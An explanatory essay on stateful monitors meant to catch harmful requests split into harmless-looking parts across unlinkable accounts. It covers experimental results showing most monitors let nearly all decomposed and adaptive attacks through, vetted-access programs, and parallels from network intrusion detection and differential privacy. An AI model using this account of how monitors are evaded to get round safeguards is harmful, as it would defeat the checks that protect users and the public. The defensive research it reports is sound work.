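Counting every refusal means that someone who gives up after sixteen adds sixteen to the total. If each honest person counts only once, the ideal defender's tradeoff is the same however many attempts people make. Retries also do damage that doesn't depend on how refusals are counted. Attackers learn from each decision what gets through, but the service never finds out whether a refusal stopped an attacker or an honest user. In simulations, an attacker that adapted to the service's decisions had a median success rate of 99.4 percent, compared with 47.2 percent for one that didn't.

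### Ten policies on the same tasks

To test working monitors, the researchers needed harmful tasks that could be split into acceptable parts. They wrote synthetic cybersecurity programming tasks and ran them only on their own isolated computers. A task qualified if two commercial models refused the whole task, a small local model couldn't do it alone, and the answers to its separate parts passed automatic tests and worked when combined. Of 491 tasks, 262 qualified, and 91 of those had enough matched benign requests for every operation.

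Software generated each matched benign request by placing the attack request's operation in a harmless setting. It kept the benign request only if the service's answer passed the same test as the answer to the attack request. The researchers then rotated which request counted as the attacker's without changing the traffic. A monitor therefore couldn't succeed by recognizing the style of the attack requests.

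The researchers allowed each monitor to refuse at most 1 percent of matched benign requests and 0.5 percent of background traffic. They set the thresholds on one group of tasks and kept them fixed for the tests. The main test used 21 of the 91 tasks, and a second test used 23 tasks of kinds new to the monitors. Each cell gives the attack success rate with one attempt, then the share of matched benign requests refused.

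| Policy (percent) | Main test | Unfamiliar kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Classifier of wording | 94.6 / 1.3 | 100 / 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 100 / 0 | 99.0 / 0.3 |
| TwinGate | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Clustering monitor | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Judge with a running summary of earlier requests | 97.6 / 0.6 | 2.5 / 64.7 |
| Judge with descriptions of the protected tasks | 94.4 / 1.4 | 48.6 / 19.0 |
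| Neutral ledger with a separate judge | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Matching to known operations | 93.9 / 1.4 | 83.5 / 4.6 |
| Exact record of operations (not deployable) | 0 / 22.3 | 0 / 25.5 |

In the main test, the best deployable policy within both limits was the running summary, an adaptation of Chen and colleagues' conversation monitor. It let 97.6 percent of attacks through. On unfamiliar tasks, with the same threshold, it stopped nearly every attack but also refused two-thirds of the matched benign requests. Even when thresholds for those tasks were chosen with hindsight, most attacks got past the monitors. The lowest attack success rate was 96 percent at a refusal rate of 1 percent, and 60 percent at a refusal rate of 10 percent.

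The table's rows for deployable monitors are weaker evidence than they look. To save computing time, the monitors that rely on a language model as judge all used one with 2 billion parameters, and it read at most the first 400 characters of each request. The matched benign requests opened with background text, typically about 1,900 characters long, so the judge almost never reached the request itself. TwinGate read about 4 percent of a typical request. The researchers found these faults and repaired TwinGate's input, but it still had no useful threshold within the limits. Even so, the table doesn't show what the original systems could do with a strong model.

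The last row is more convincing because its policy looks up each request's operation in the researchers' own answer key, instead of relying on a language model that could misread the request. When the policy keeps one record for the whole service, it stops every attack but refuses more than a fifth of the matched benign requests, since it treats all users as one person. With a separate record for each linkable group, it refuses nobody, and an attacker who spreads the work over new accounts always succeeds.

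Whether a fifth is too many depends on the service. Matched benign requests made up 0.06 percent of the harmless traffic in one of the paper's simulations, so refusing a quarter of them would affect fewer than 2 in 10,000 harmless requests. The researchers warn that this way of counting can understate a monitor's burden on users, because the refusals all fall on the few people who need those operations for their work. A company might still accept that burden. Anthropic accepted a much greater one when it launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology queries blocked.

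### Why other tests found that memory works

These results seem to contradict the successes of stateful monitors, but the tests make different assumptions.

| Test | Harmless traffic | What connects the parts | What a refusal means |
|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | Conversations with the same technical vocabulary | One conversation | The episode ends |
| Memory for each account | Harmless questions, split in the same way | One account | The user loses access |
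| Clustering monitor | Recorded coding and web sessions | Similar meaning | The campaign counts as caught |
| TwinGate | Mostly general instructions | Similar aim | The attack counts as caught |
| Unlinkable identities | Matched benign requests and background traffic | Nothing reliable | The attacker can try again |

The choice of harmless traffic probably matters most. Brown and colleagues included no matched benign requests, and their rules prohibited help with exploits from security contests, so an honest contestant who asked for the same step would have counted as an attacker. A monitor can therefore do well under those conditions by recognizing the subject. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, five of the monitors' scores separated requests for the protected operations from background traffic with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99. When the same five scores were used to separate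 attack requests from matched benign ones, with the telltale background text removed, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.54, about the same as guessing.

The two papers also define success differently. Brown and colleagues count an attack as failed after one refusal, but in the newer paper the attacker can still succeed by getting the missing answer later. The first definition suits a company that investigates after a refusal and closes the accounts involved, and the second suits one that only blocks the request. Brown and colleagues' red-teamers could also try again, and the monitor held up fairly well, but an attacker who reuses variants of a failed attempt leaves more evidence for the monitor to find.

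I don't think either result refutes the other. Memory helps when the parts of an attack share something that honest requests lack, as they often do in real attacks. For example, the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code made requests faster than people could type them. The theorem describes a patient attacker who has removed every such trace, and nobody has published figures on how common such attackers are. Public datasets don't record who pools answers or which accounts belong together, so the researchers had to invent both.

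The evidence has other limits. All the tasks are synthetic and about cybersecurity, nearly all the matched benign requests in the main set came from one text generator, and the protected service was a set of DeepSeek models as they stood in July 2026. The percentages could be quite different in biology, or on a service with real customers. The two-worlds argument doesn't depend on this evidence.

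### Verified users and vetted access

The limit applies to rules that use only the traffic. A service can avoid it by using information from other sources or by restricting what people can do with the answers.

The most developed remedy is to check who the users are. In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), OpenAI ties wider access to better evidence about the user, the systems they are working on, and whether the owner of those systems has agreed. A prompt can't establish any of these. In terms of the model, vetting makes honest professionals a recognizable group, so the service can answer them and refuse the same operation to everyone else.

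Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
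| Specialized | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, reviewed with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations give their registration details, and the higher tiers require evidence of real security work. Anthropic also tries to limit the damage from stolen credentials. The Defense tier currently requires new API keys at least every seven days and will stop accepting long-lived keys on December 15. The two higher tiers require customers to turn API keys off.

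OpenAI launched its program, Daybreak, in May 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that two new tiers, Blue and Red, followed in August. Blue reduces refusals for defensive work. Red, which individuals can't apply for, adds specialized cyber models and covers penetration testing. OpenAI also bans customers from reselling their access or passing other people's requests through it. Without that ban, one approved account could hide many unknown users, and the service would again be able to link a group of requests while knowing little about who gets the answers.

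A verified identity shows only who opened an account, and a vetted employee can still misuse the account or share answers with someone outside. Verification does make getting caught more serious, because a banned user can't simply return under a new name.

### Making new accounts expensive

A service can also limit both splitting and retrying by making each extra identity cost money. An individual who wants Daybreak Blue needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. OpenAI requires the key to protect accounts from theft, but it also makes a second account more expensive. Suppose a verified account costs an attacker $200 in fees, equipment and borrowed documents. An attack with six parts, each from its own account, then costs $1,200, and more if the service blocks some of the accounts. That might deter a casual attacker, but it would be unlikely to deter a state intelligence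 service.

Verification also burdens honest users. According to OpenAI, Daybreak isn't available in every region, and support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Some Blue users also lost access because of a technical error at OpenAI and had to reapply with no guarantee of getting it back. To qualify for Anthropic's Red Team tier, a small testing firm without the usual industry credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent work. A skilled tester working alone at a new firm would not qualify by that route.

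The companies also gain considerable power over who can do this work. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to an early version of Mythos. It adds that more than 200 companies and governments had access by June.

Identity checks create a privacy risk. Anthropic runs these checks through an outside company, Persona, and says it uses the verification data only to confirm who someone is. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic's help page doesn't disclose how long Persona keeps the documents. The article also cites a US Government Accountability Office warning about concentrating sensitive identity data with a few vendors.

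### Keeping records long enough to connect accounts

Even reliable account links are of little use if the service deletes the traffic at once. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company began storing data for 30 days with Fable 5 because the most sophisticated misuse can run across many sessions and accounts. Many customers found it hard to use models on those terms, especially in regulated industries. Banks, law firms and drug companies, for example, often work under rules about who may see their information.

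Anthropic's compromise keeps the logs in cloud storage that the customer controls, under the customer's own encryption keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials. They send any flags to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read the data. The announcement doesn't explain whether the systems compare one customer's logs with another's, which they would have to do to catch an attack spread over several customers. The two-worlds argument also applies to stored traffic, however long a period it covers.

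### Limiting what people can collect

Another approach is to offer a powerful model only through a product with a narrow purpose. In August 2026 Anthropic made Mythos 5 available in Claude Security, which scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* reports that users receive only certain outputs, such as the vulnerability or the patch, and that a person must approve each fix. In the paper's terms, the product offers fewer operations, so an attacker can assemble fewer harmful tasks from them.

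The remaining outputs can still help an attacker. Anthropic acknowledges that people sometimes build exploits from published vulnerability reports or from a patch. The narrow design also blocks professionals who need to test attacks as well as find flaws. Anthropic directs them to its verification program.

That program applies the same idea to security firms that want to serve their own clients. A firm can get approval for a managed service, in which its staff operate Claude and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. It can also get approval for a defensive product whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let clients write their own prompts. These rules make it harder for a firm's clients to collect raw answers and pool them, though a firm offering a managed service has to pay staff to operate Claude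 and review the work.

Finally, a service can put the check where someone uses the answers. An agent that may act only on systems whose owner has given permission is less useful to an intruder, even if each request looks innocent. The newspaper could ask prize winners to solve a short puzzle in its office, so that it would no longer matter who had pooled hints, but honest winners would have to make the trip. The newspaper can do this only because it controls the prize. An AI company rarely controls the place where a harmful answer is used, unless its own agent is doing the work.

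## How the same problem played out in computer security

Defenders of networks and databases have spent decades linking the parts of attacks that were split up. Their record gives some idea of how well such fixes last once attackers adapt.

### Packets that a monitor reads one at a time

Computers send data over the internet in packets, which can arrive out of order, and the receiving machine puts the contents back together. A network intrusion detection system copies passing packets and searches them for signs of known attacks. If it searches each packet separately, it misses any text split across packets. For example, a search for the word "crane" would find nothing if one packet ended with "cra" and the next began with "ne".

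The obvious repair is stream reassembly, in which the monitor stores the pieces, sorts them by the packets' position numbers, and searches the joined text. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, tested four popular commercial products and found that none did this properly. All four detected a well-known web attack when it arrived normally, but none detected it in any test that broke its packets into fragments. One product could reassemble fragments, but its text search still failed on a fragmented stream.

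The monitor also has to reassemble packets the same way the target machine does. Suppose one packet carries letters 1 to 4 of a word, "cran", and the next carries letters 4 and 5, "te". The packets disagree about the fourth letter. A machine that keeps the older data gets "crane", and one that keeps the newer data gets "crate". Ptacek and Newsham found that operating systems of the time differed in this way, so a monitor could follow a sensible rule for joining the pieces and still search different text from what the target assembled.

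A monitor can make two kinds of error about which packets the target accepts. If it accepts a packet that the target rejects, the extra text can break up the pattern it is searching for. If it rejects a packet that the target accepts, it misses part of the attack. Making the monitor stricter reduces the first error and increases the second. Ptacek and Newsham concluded that the packets alone often don't contain enough information to predict what the target will do with them, so better analysis of the same packets can't solve the problem.

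The monitor's other weakness was limited memory. Each computer on a network tracks only its own connections, but the monitor has to track those of every computer. It must eventually discard old records, so it misses attacks that outlast them. A monitor that only reads a copy of the traffic also "fails open", meaning that packets keep flowing unchecked when it runs out of memory.

### Rewriting the traffic

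Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, considered several ways to deal with ambiguous packets. A monitor could keep a catalog of every machine on the network and how it behaves, but a large site would struggle to keep the catalog accurate. The monitor could instead follow every possible interpretation in parallel, but each ambiguous piece can double the number of interpretations. Ten pieces can produce 1,024 interpretations, and thirty can produce more than a billion.

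Their own solution was a traffic normalizer, a device that sits in the path of incoming traffic and removes the ambiguity before the traffic reaches the monitor or the target.

1. It holds the fragments of a packet until it has all of them, then reassembles the packet and sends it on.
2. It remembers data that the target has not yet acknowledged. If a later copy differs, it replaces the new data with the original.
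3. It resets or removes optional settings that machines interpret differently.

In the crossword example, the normalizer changes "te" to "ne", so both the monitor and the target get "crane". The monitor no longer needs information about which rule the target follows.

Handley and colleagues went through every field in the packet headers, identified 73 such corrections, and implemented 54 of them. On an inexpensive PC, their program normalized about 101,000 packets of ordinary traffic per second, compared with 727,000 when it only copied them. They judged this fast enough for a site like their own.

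An attacker can still fill a normalizer's memory with fragments of packets that will never be completed. The normalizer therefore limits the memory for fragments and discards the oldest ones when that memory is full. Discarding fragments is safer for a normalizer than for a passive monitor, because the discarded fragments never reach the target. However, it reduces performance and disrupts some legitimate connections.

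Some corrections also damage legitimate traffic. One breaks traceroute, a standard tool for finding where a connection fails, and another can slow high-speed long-distance connections. Handley and colleagues leave these tradeoffs to each site.

They also found an ambiguity that no normalizer can remove. The protocol lets a sender mark one character as urgent. If the sender marks the "b" in "robot", the receiving program gets either "robot" or "root", depending on one of its settings. Both are valid, and the packets don't show which one the program will get.

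### The price of memory

*Robust TCP Stream Reassembly In the Presence of Adversaries* (Dharmapurikar and Paxson, 2005) measured how much memory reassembly needs, using traffic from five sites with between 3,000 and 50,000 computers. Storing packets that arrived ahead of a missing one never took more than 560 kilobytes, which was very little even then. Nearly all the memory in a secure design is there to handle attackers, who can deliberately leave gaps in many connections and never fill them.

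The design limits each connection to 25 kilobytes of stored data and lets each outside computer have only one connection with a gap at a time. When memory runs out, it discards stored data at random, so most of what it discards belongs to whoever is filling the memory. The one-gap rule rarely affects honest users, since at most 0.5 percent of the gaps in the measured traffic overlapped with another gap from the same outside computer.

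With 512 megabytes, an attacker needs about 20,000 computers (512 megabytes divided by 25 kilobytes) before honest users lose anything. Beyond that point, the rate at which the system discards honest users' data is at first roughly

e = r C² L / M²,

where C is the number of attacking computers, r is the speed at which each sends data, L is the memory that honest connections occupy and M is the total memory. Doubling the number of attackers quadruples the damage, and doubling the memory cuts it to a quarter. Dharmapurikar and Paxson accept that no design eliminates the damage. They offer a way to calculate how many computers an attacker would need, much as verification adds a price to each new AI account.

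That burden depends on the attacker having to use separate computers. The equivalent for an AI service would be to limit the number of suspicious but incomplete sets of requests from each account. This would cause little disruption only if honest users rarely produced such sets.

### Monitors that fell out of date

Reassembly is now standard, but the mismatches Ptacek and Newsham described remain. *Overlapping data in network protocols* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used monitors, Snort, Suricata and Zeek, on all nine ways two pieces of data can overlap. It compared the monitors with four families of operating systems, which gives 36 comparisons for each protocol. The table shows how often a monitor joined the pieces differently from the machine it was protecting. IPv4 and IPv6 are two versions of the protocol that carries packets, and TCP puts their contents in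 order.

| Monitor (percent of cases that differ) | IPv4 | IPv6 | TCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snort | 11 | 17 | 3 |
| Suricata | 22 | 25 | 3 |
| Zeek | 25 | 78 | 31 |

Snort and Suricata do better than Zeek because an operator can specify which operating system each machine runs, while Zeek applies one rule to every machine. None of the IPv4 or IPv6 overlaps in the test could hide an attack from Snort, although some could make Snort register data that the target never accepted.

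Some of the errors arise because the monitored systems change. Snort and Suricata base their rules for overlapping data on studies of operating systems published in 2005 and 2007, and Windows and Linux have since changed how they handle such data in IPv4. A monitor that was right about these systems in 2007 could therefore become wrong even if nobody changed the monitor. AI companies replace their models far more often than operating systems change this behavior, and a monitor that predicts what a model will do with a prompt needs new tests for each replacement.

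Handling every pair of pieces correctly doesn't guarantee handling three correctly. In *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data*, Aubard, Mazel and colleagues (2025) tested all 409 possible arrangements of three pieces. They could deduce how a system handled three pieces from how it handled two for only 25 of the 61 systems they analyzed. They advise against applying rules for pairs to larger sets, as monitors currently do.

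### Correlating events inside a computer

A monitor that runs on the target machine avoids much of this guesswork because it can use the operating system's records. Early versions learned which short sequences of system calls (a program's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file) were normal for each program, and flagged unfamiliar ones. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) showed that an intruder can sometimes achieve a harmful goal using sequences the monitor treats as normal. Later researchers found that malicious software could also divide its work among several processes (running programs) so that no single process looked suspicious enough to trigger an alarm.

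Defenders responded by correlating events across the whole machine. One way to do this is with a provenance graph, which has a point for every process, file and network address, and an arrow wherever data passed from one to another. If one process downloads a file, a second opens it and a third sends out customer records, the graph connects the three even when each step looks ordinary. For an AI agent that works with files, the same method could connect the crossword reader's two conversations through the file of saved hints.

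The graph can also connect unrelated events. A web browser that stays open all day reads thousands of inputs and writes hundreds of files, and the operating system's records usually don't show which input affected which file. To avoid missing a real dependency, a monitor has to treat every file as possibly depending on everything the browser read earlier. Investigators call this dependency explosion. A similar problem occurs when an AI service's monitor groups one attacker's requests with those of many honest users.

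Published tests of these systems often report almost perfect detection. Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, rebuilt eight leading systems in a common framework and concluded that they were not ready for practical use. They identified nine shortcomings, and their own much simpler detector performed well compared with the eight systems. Goyal, Han and colleagues (2023) had already shown that mimicry also works against provenance graphs. Correlation supplies evidence that separate monitors lack, but high scores on a few recorded attacks are a poor guide to how it will perform against an intruder who knows about it.

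### Harmless statistics that reveal a secret

Databases present the problem in a form that allows exact calculation. Suppose the newspaper lets analysts ask for salary totals but refuses any question about fewer than 20 people. An analyst asks two questions:

- What is the total salary of all 40 people in the newsroom? The answer is $2,400,000.
- What is the total salary of the 39 people in the newsroom other than the crossword editor? The answer is $2,310,000.

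Each answer is a harmless statistic about a large group. Subtracting one from the other gives the editor's salary, $90,000. Raising the minimum group size to 30 wouldn't help, because both groups would still be large enough.

The newspaper could keep a record of past questions and refuse any new one whose answer, combined with earlier answers, would expose someone. This stops the subtraction if one analyst asks both questions, but refusals can also reveal information. Suppose an analyst learns that the highest salary among Ann, Bob and Carol is $90,000 and then asks for the highest between Ann and Bob. If the newspaper refuses only when the true answer would expose Carol, the analyst can infer from a refusal that Carol earns $90,000. To be safe, the newspaper has to decide whether to refuse without looking at the true answer, so it refuses harmless questions more often.

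Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, takes a different approach. It adds random noise to every answer, so that the answer hardly depends on any one person. If D and D′ are two databases that differ in one person's record, and M is the randomized method of answering, then for every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A small ε means strong privacy. With ε at 0.1, including someone's record can make any result at most about 1.11 times as likely.

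For a total, the noise must be large enough to hide the biggest contribution one person can make. If the newspaper caps salaries at $200,000 in its calculations and sets ε to 1, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about $283,000. The difference between the two newsroom totals then has a standard deviation of $400,000, which hides the editor's $90,000. The noise also makes the newsroom total wrong by about 12 percent, typically, which is a serious loss for an honest analyst. For a company with 4,000 employees and the same average salary, the same noise is about 0.1 percent of the total.

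An analyst could repeat a question 100 times and average the answers, which would cut the noise to a tenth. Differential privacy prevents this with a budget. One answer can change the relative likelihood of the two databases by a factor of at most e^ε, so k answers can change it by at most

e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε).

If answering each question causes a privacy loss of at most ε, answering k questions causes a total loss of at most kε. A newspaper that allows a total loss of 1 can answer ten questions at 0.1 each, and then it has to stop. Glukhov and colleagues' limit on what a language model's answers leak has much the same form. When there are many questions, each with a small loss, a more precise calculation gives a total that grows roughly with the square root of k, if the newspaper accepts a tiny chance that the guarantee fails.

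The guarantee depends on the combined budget of everyone who might pool their answers. Two analysts with a budget of 1 each can reach 2 together, which raises the maximum factor from about 2.7 to 7.4. With a hundred such accounts, the factor is e^100, which is too large to give any useful protection. A database owner who can't tell which analysts are colluding has to count all their questions against a single shared budget. Honest analysts then use up one another's allowance, and eventually the owner has to refuse somebody who has asked very little.

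Organizations have found strict privacy budgets hard to keep to. The US Census Bureau could use one budget for the 2020 redistricting data because it chose all the tables itself and published them once. Even so, it set the total ε at 19.61 to keep the figures accurate enough, and at that level the worst-case guarantee is very weak. Apple used differential privacy to collect data from its customers' computers. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) found that each piece of data used an ε of 1 or 2, but that the system allowed a total of up to 16 and renewed this budget every day. An AI monitor that resets with each conversation has a similar flaw.

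### Remembering similar images

Stateful monitors for image classifiers are the closest precedent for stateful monitors around language models. An attacker who can't inspect a classifier can submit thousands of slightly different versions of one picture and use the classifier's answers to find a small change that makes it mislabel the picture. Each version looks ordinary, so a stateless detector, which checks each query separately, has little evidence of an attack.

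*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a record of the pictures each account submits. The monitor converts every new picture into a vector and measures its average distance from the most similar earlier ones. If that distance is too small, the service closes the account. Honest users rarely submit long runs of nearly identical pictures, so the monitor could detect attacks with few false positives. An attacker could open another account after each ban, but an attack that needs 10,000 pictures would require 200 accounts if the monitor reacts after 50, and each account has its own cost.

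Four years later, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) reported that attackers who adapted to the monitors' rejections succeeded almost every time against several defenses of this kind.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner had tried adaptive attacks on their own monitor, so the later result was not simply due to a lack of testing. That result should lower confidence in the early figures for TwinGate and the clustering monitor, which also depend on measuring similarity. The comparison is inexact because an attacker can change a picture in many tiny ways and still use it, while a question that drifts too far from its subject gets a useless answer. Nobody yet knows how much protection that difference gives.

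### Where the comparison with language models fails

A network monitor can reassemble packets partly because the attacker needs the target to reassemble them too. Each packet must carry an address and a position number so the target can put the data together, and the monitor can use the same labels. The crossword cheat needs no such labels, because the cheat combines the answers at home. Reassembly carries over better to AI when the parts are combined inside the AI service. If the main model has to reassemble a scattered prompt, or an agent has to reopen a file from an earlier conversation, a monitor can follow the same connection.

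Packets also have a correct reassembly, which is whatever the target machine produces. The IPv4 and TCP standards don't specify which copy to keep when two pieces disagree, as Aubard and colleagues point out, but a researcher can send the pieces to the machine and record the result. No experiment of this kind can reveal a user's intentions or who will pool the answers. The "robot" example is the closest to this problem, because the right interpretation depends on something outside the traffic, and the normalizer fails there too.

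A normalizer can also overwrite conflicting data, because hardly anyone needs such data. Databases are a harder case, but an economist who wants an average salary can usually tolerate noise that hides one person's pay. Honest users of a language model often need the same thing an attacker needs, so noise would hurt both equally.

Mistakes and delays also do less harm on a network. When a device drops a TCP packet, the sender's computer sends it again, and the user may notice only a short pause. The device can also hold a piece until the missing one arrives, but an AI service can't hold back the first crossword hint until it's clear whether the same reader will ask for the other twenty-nine.
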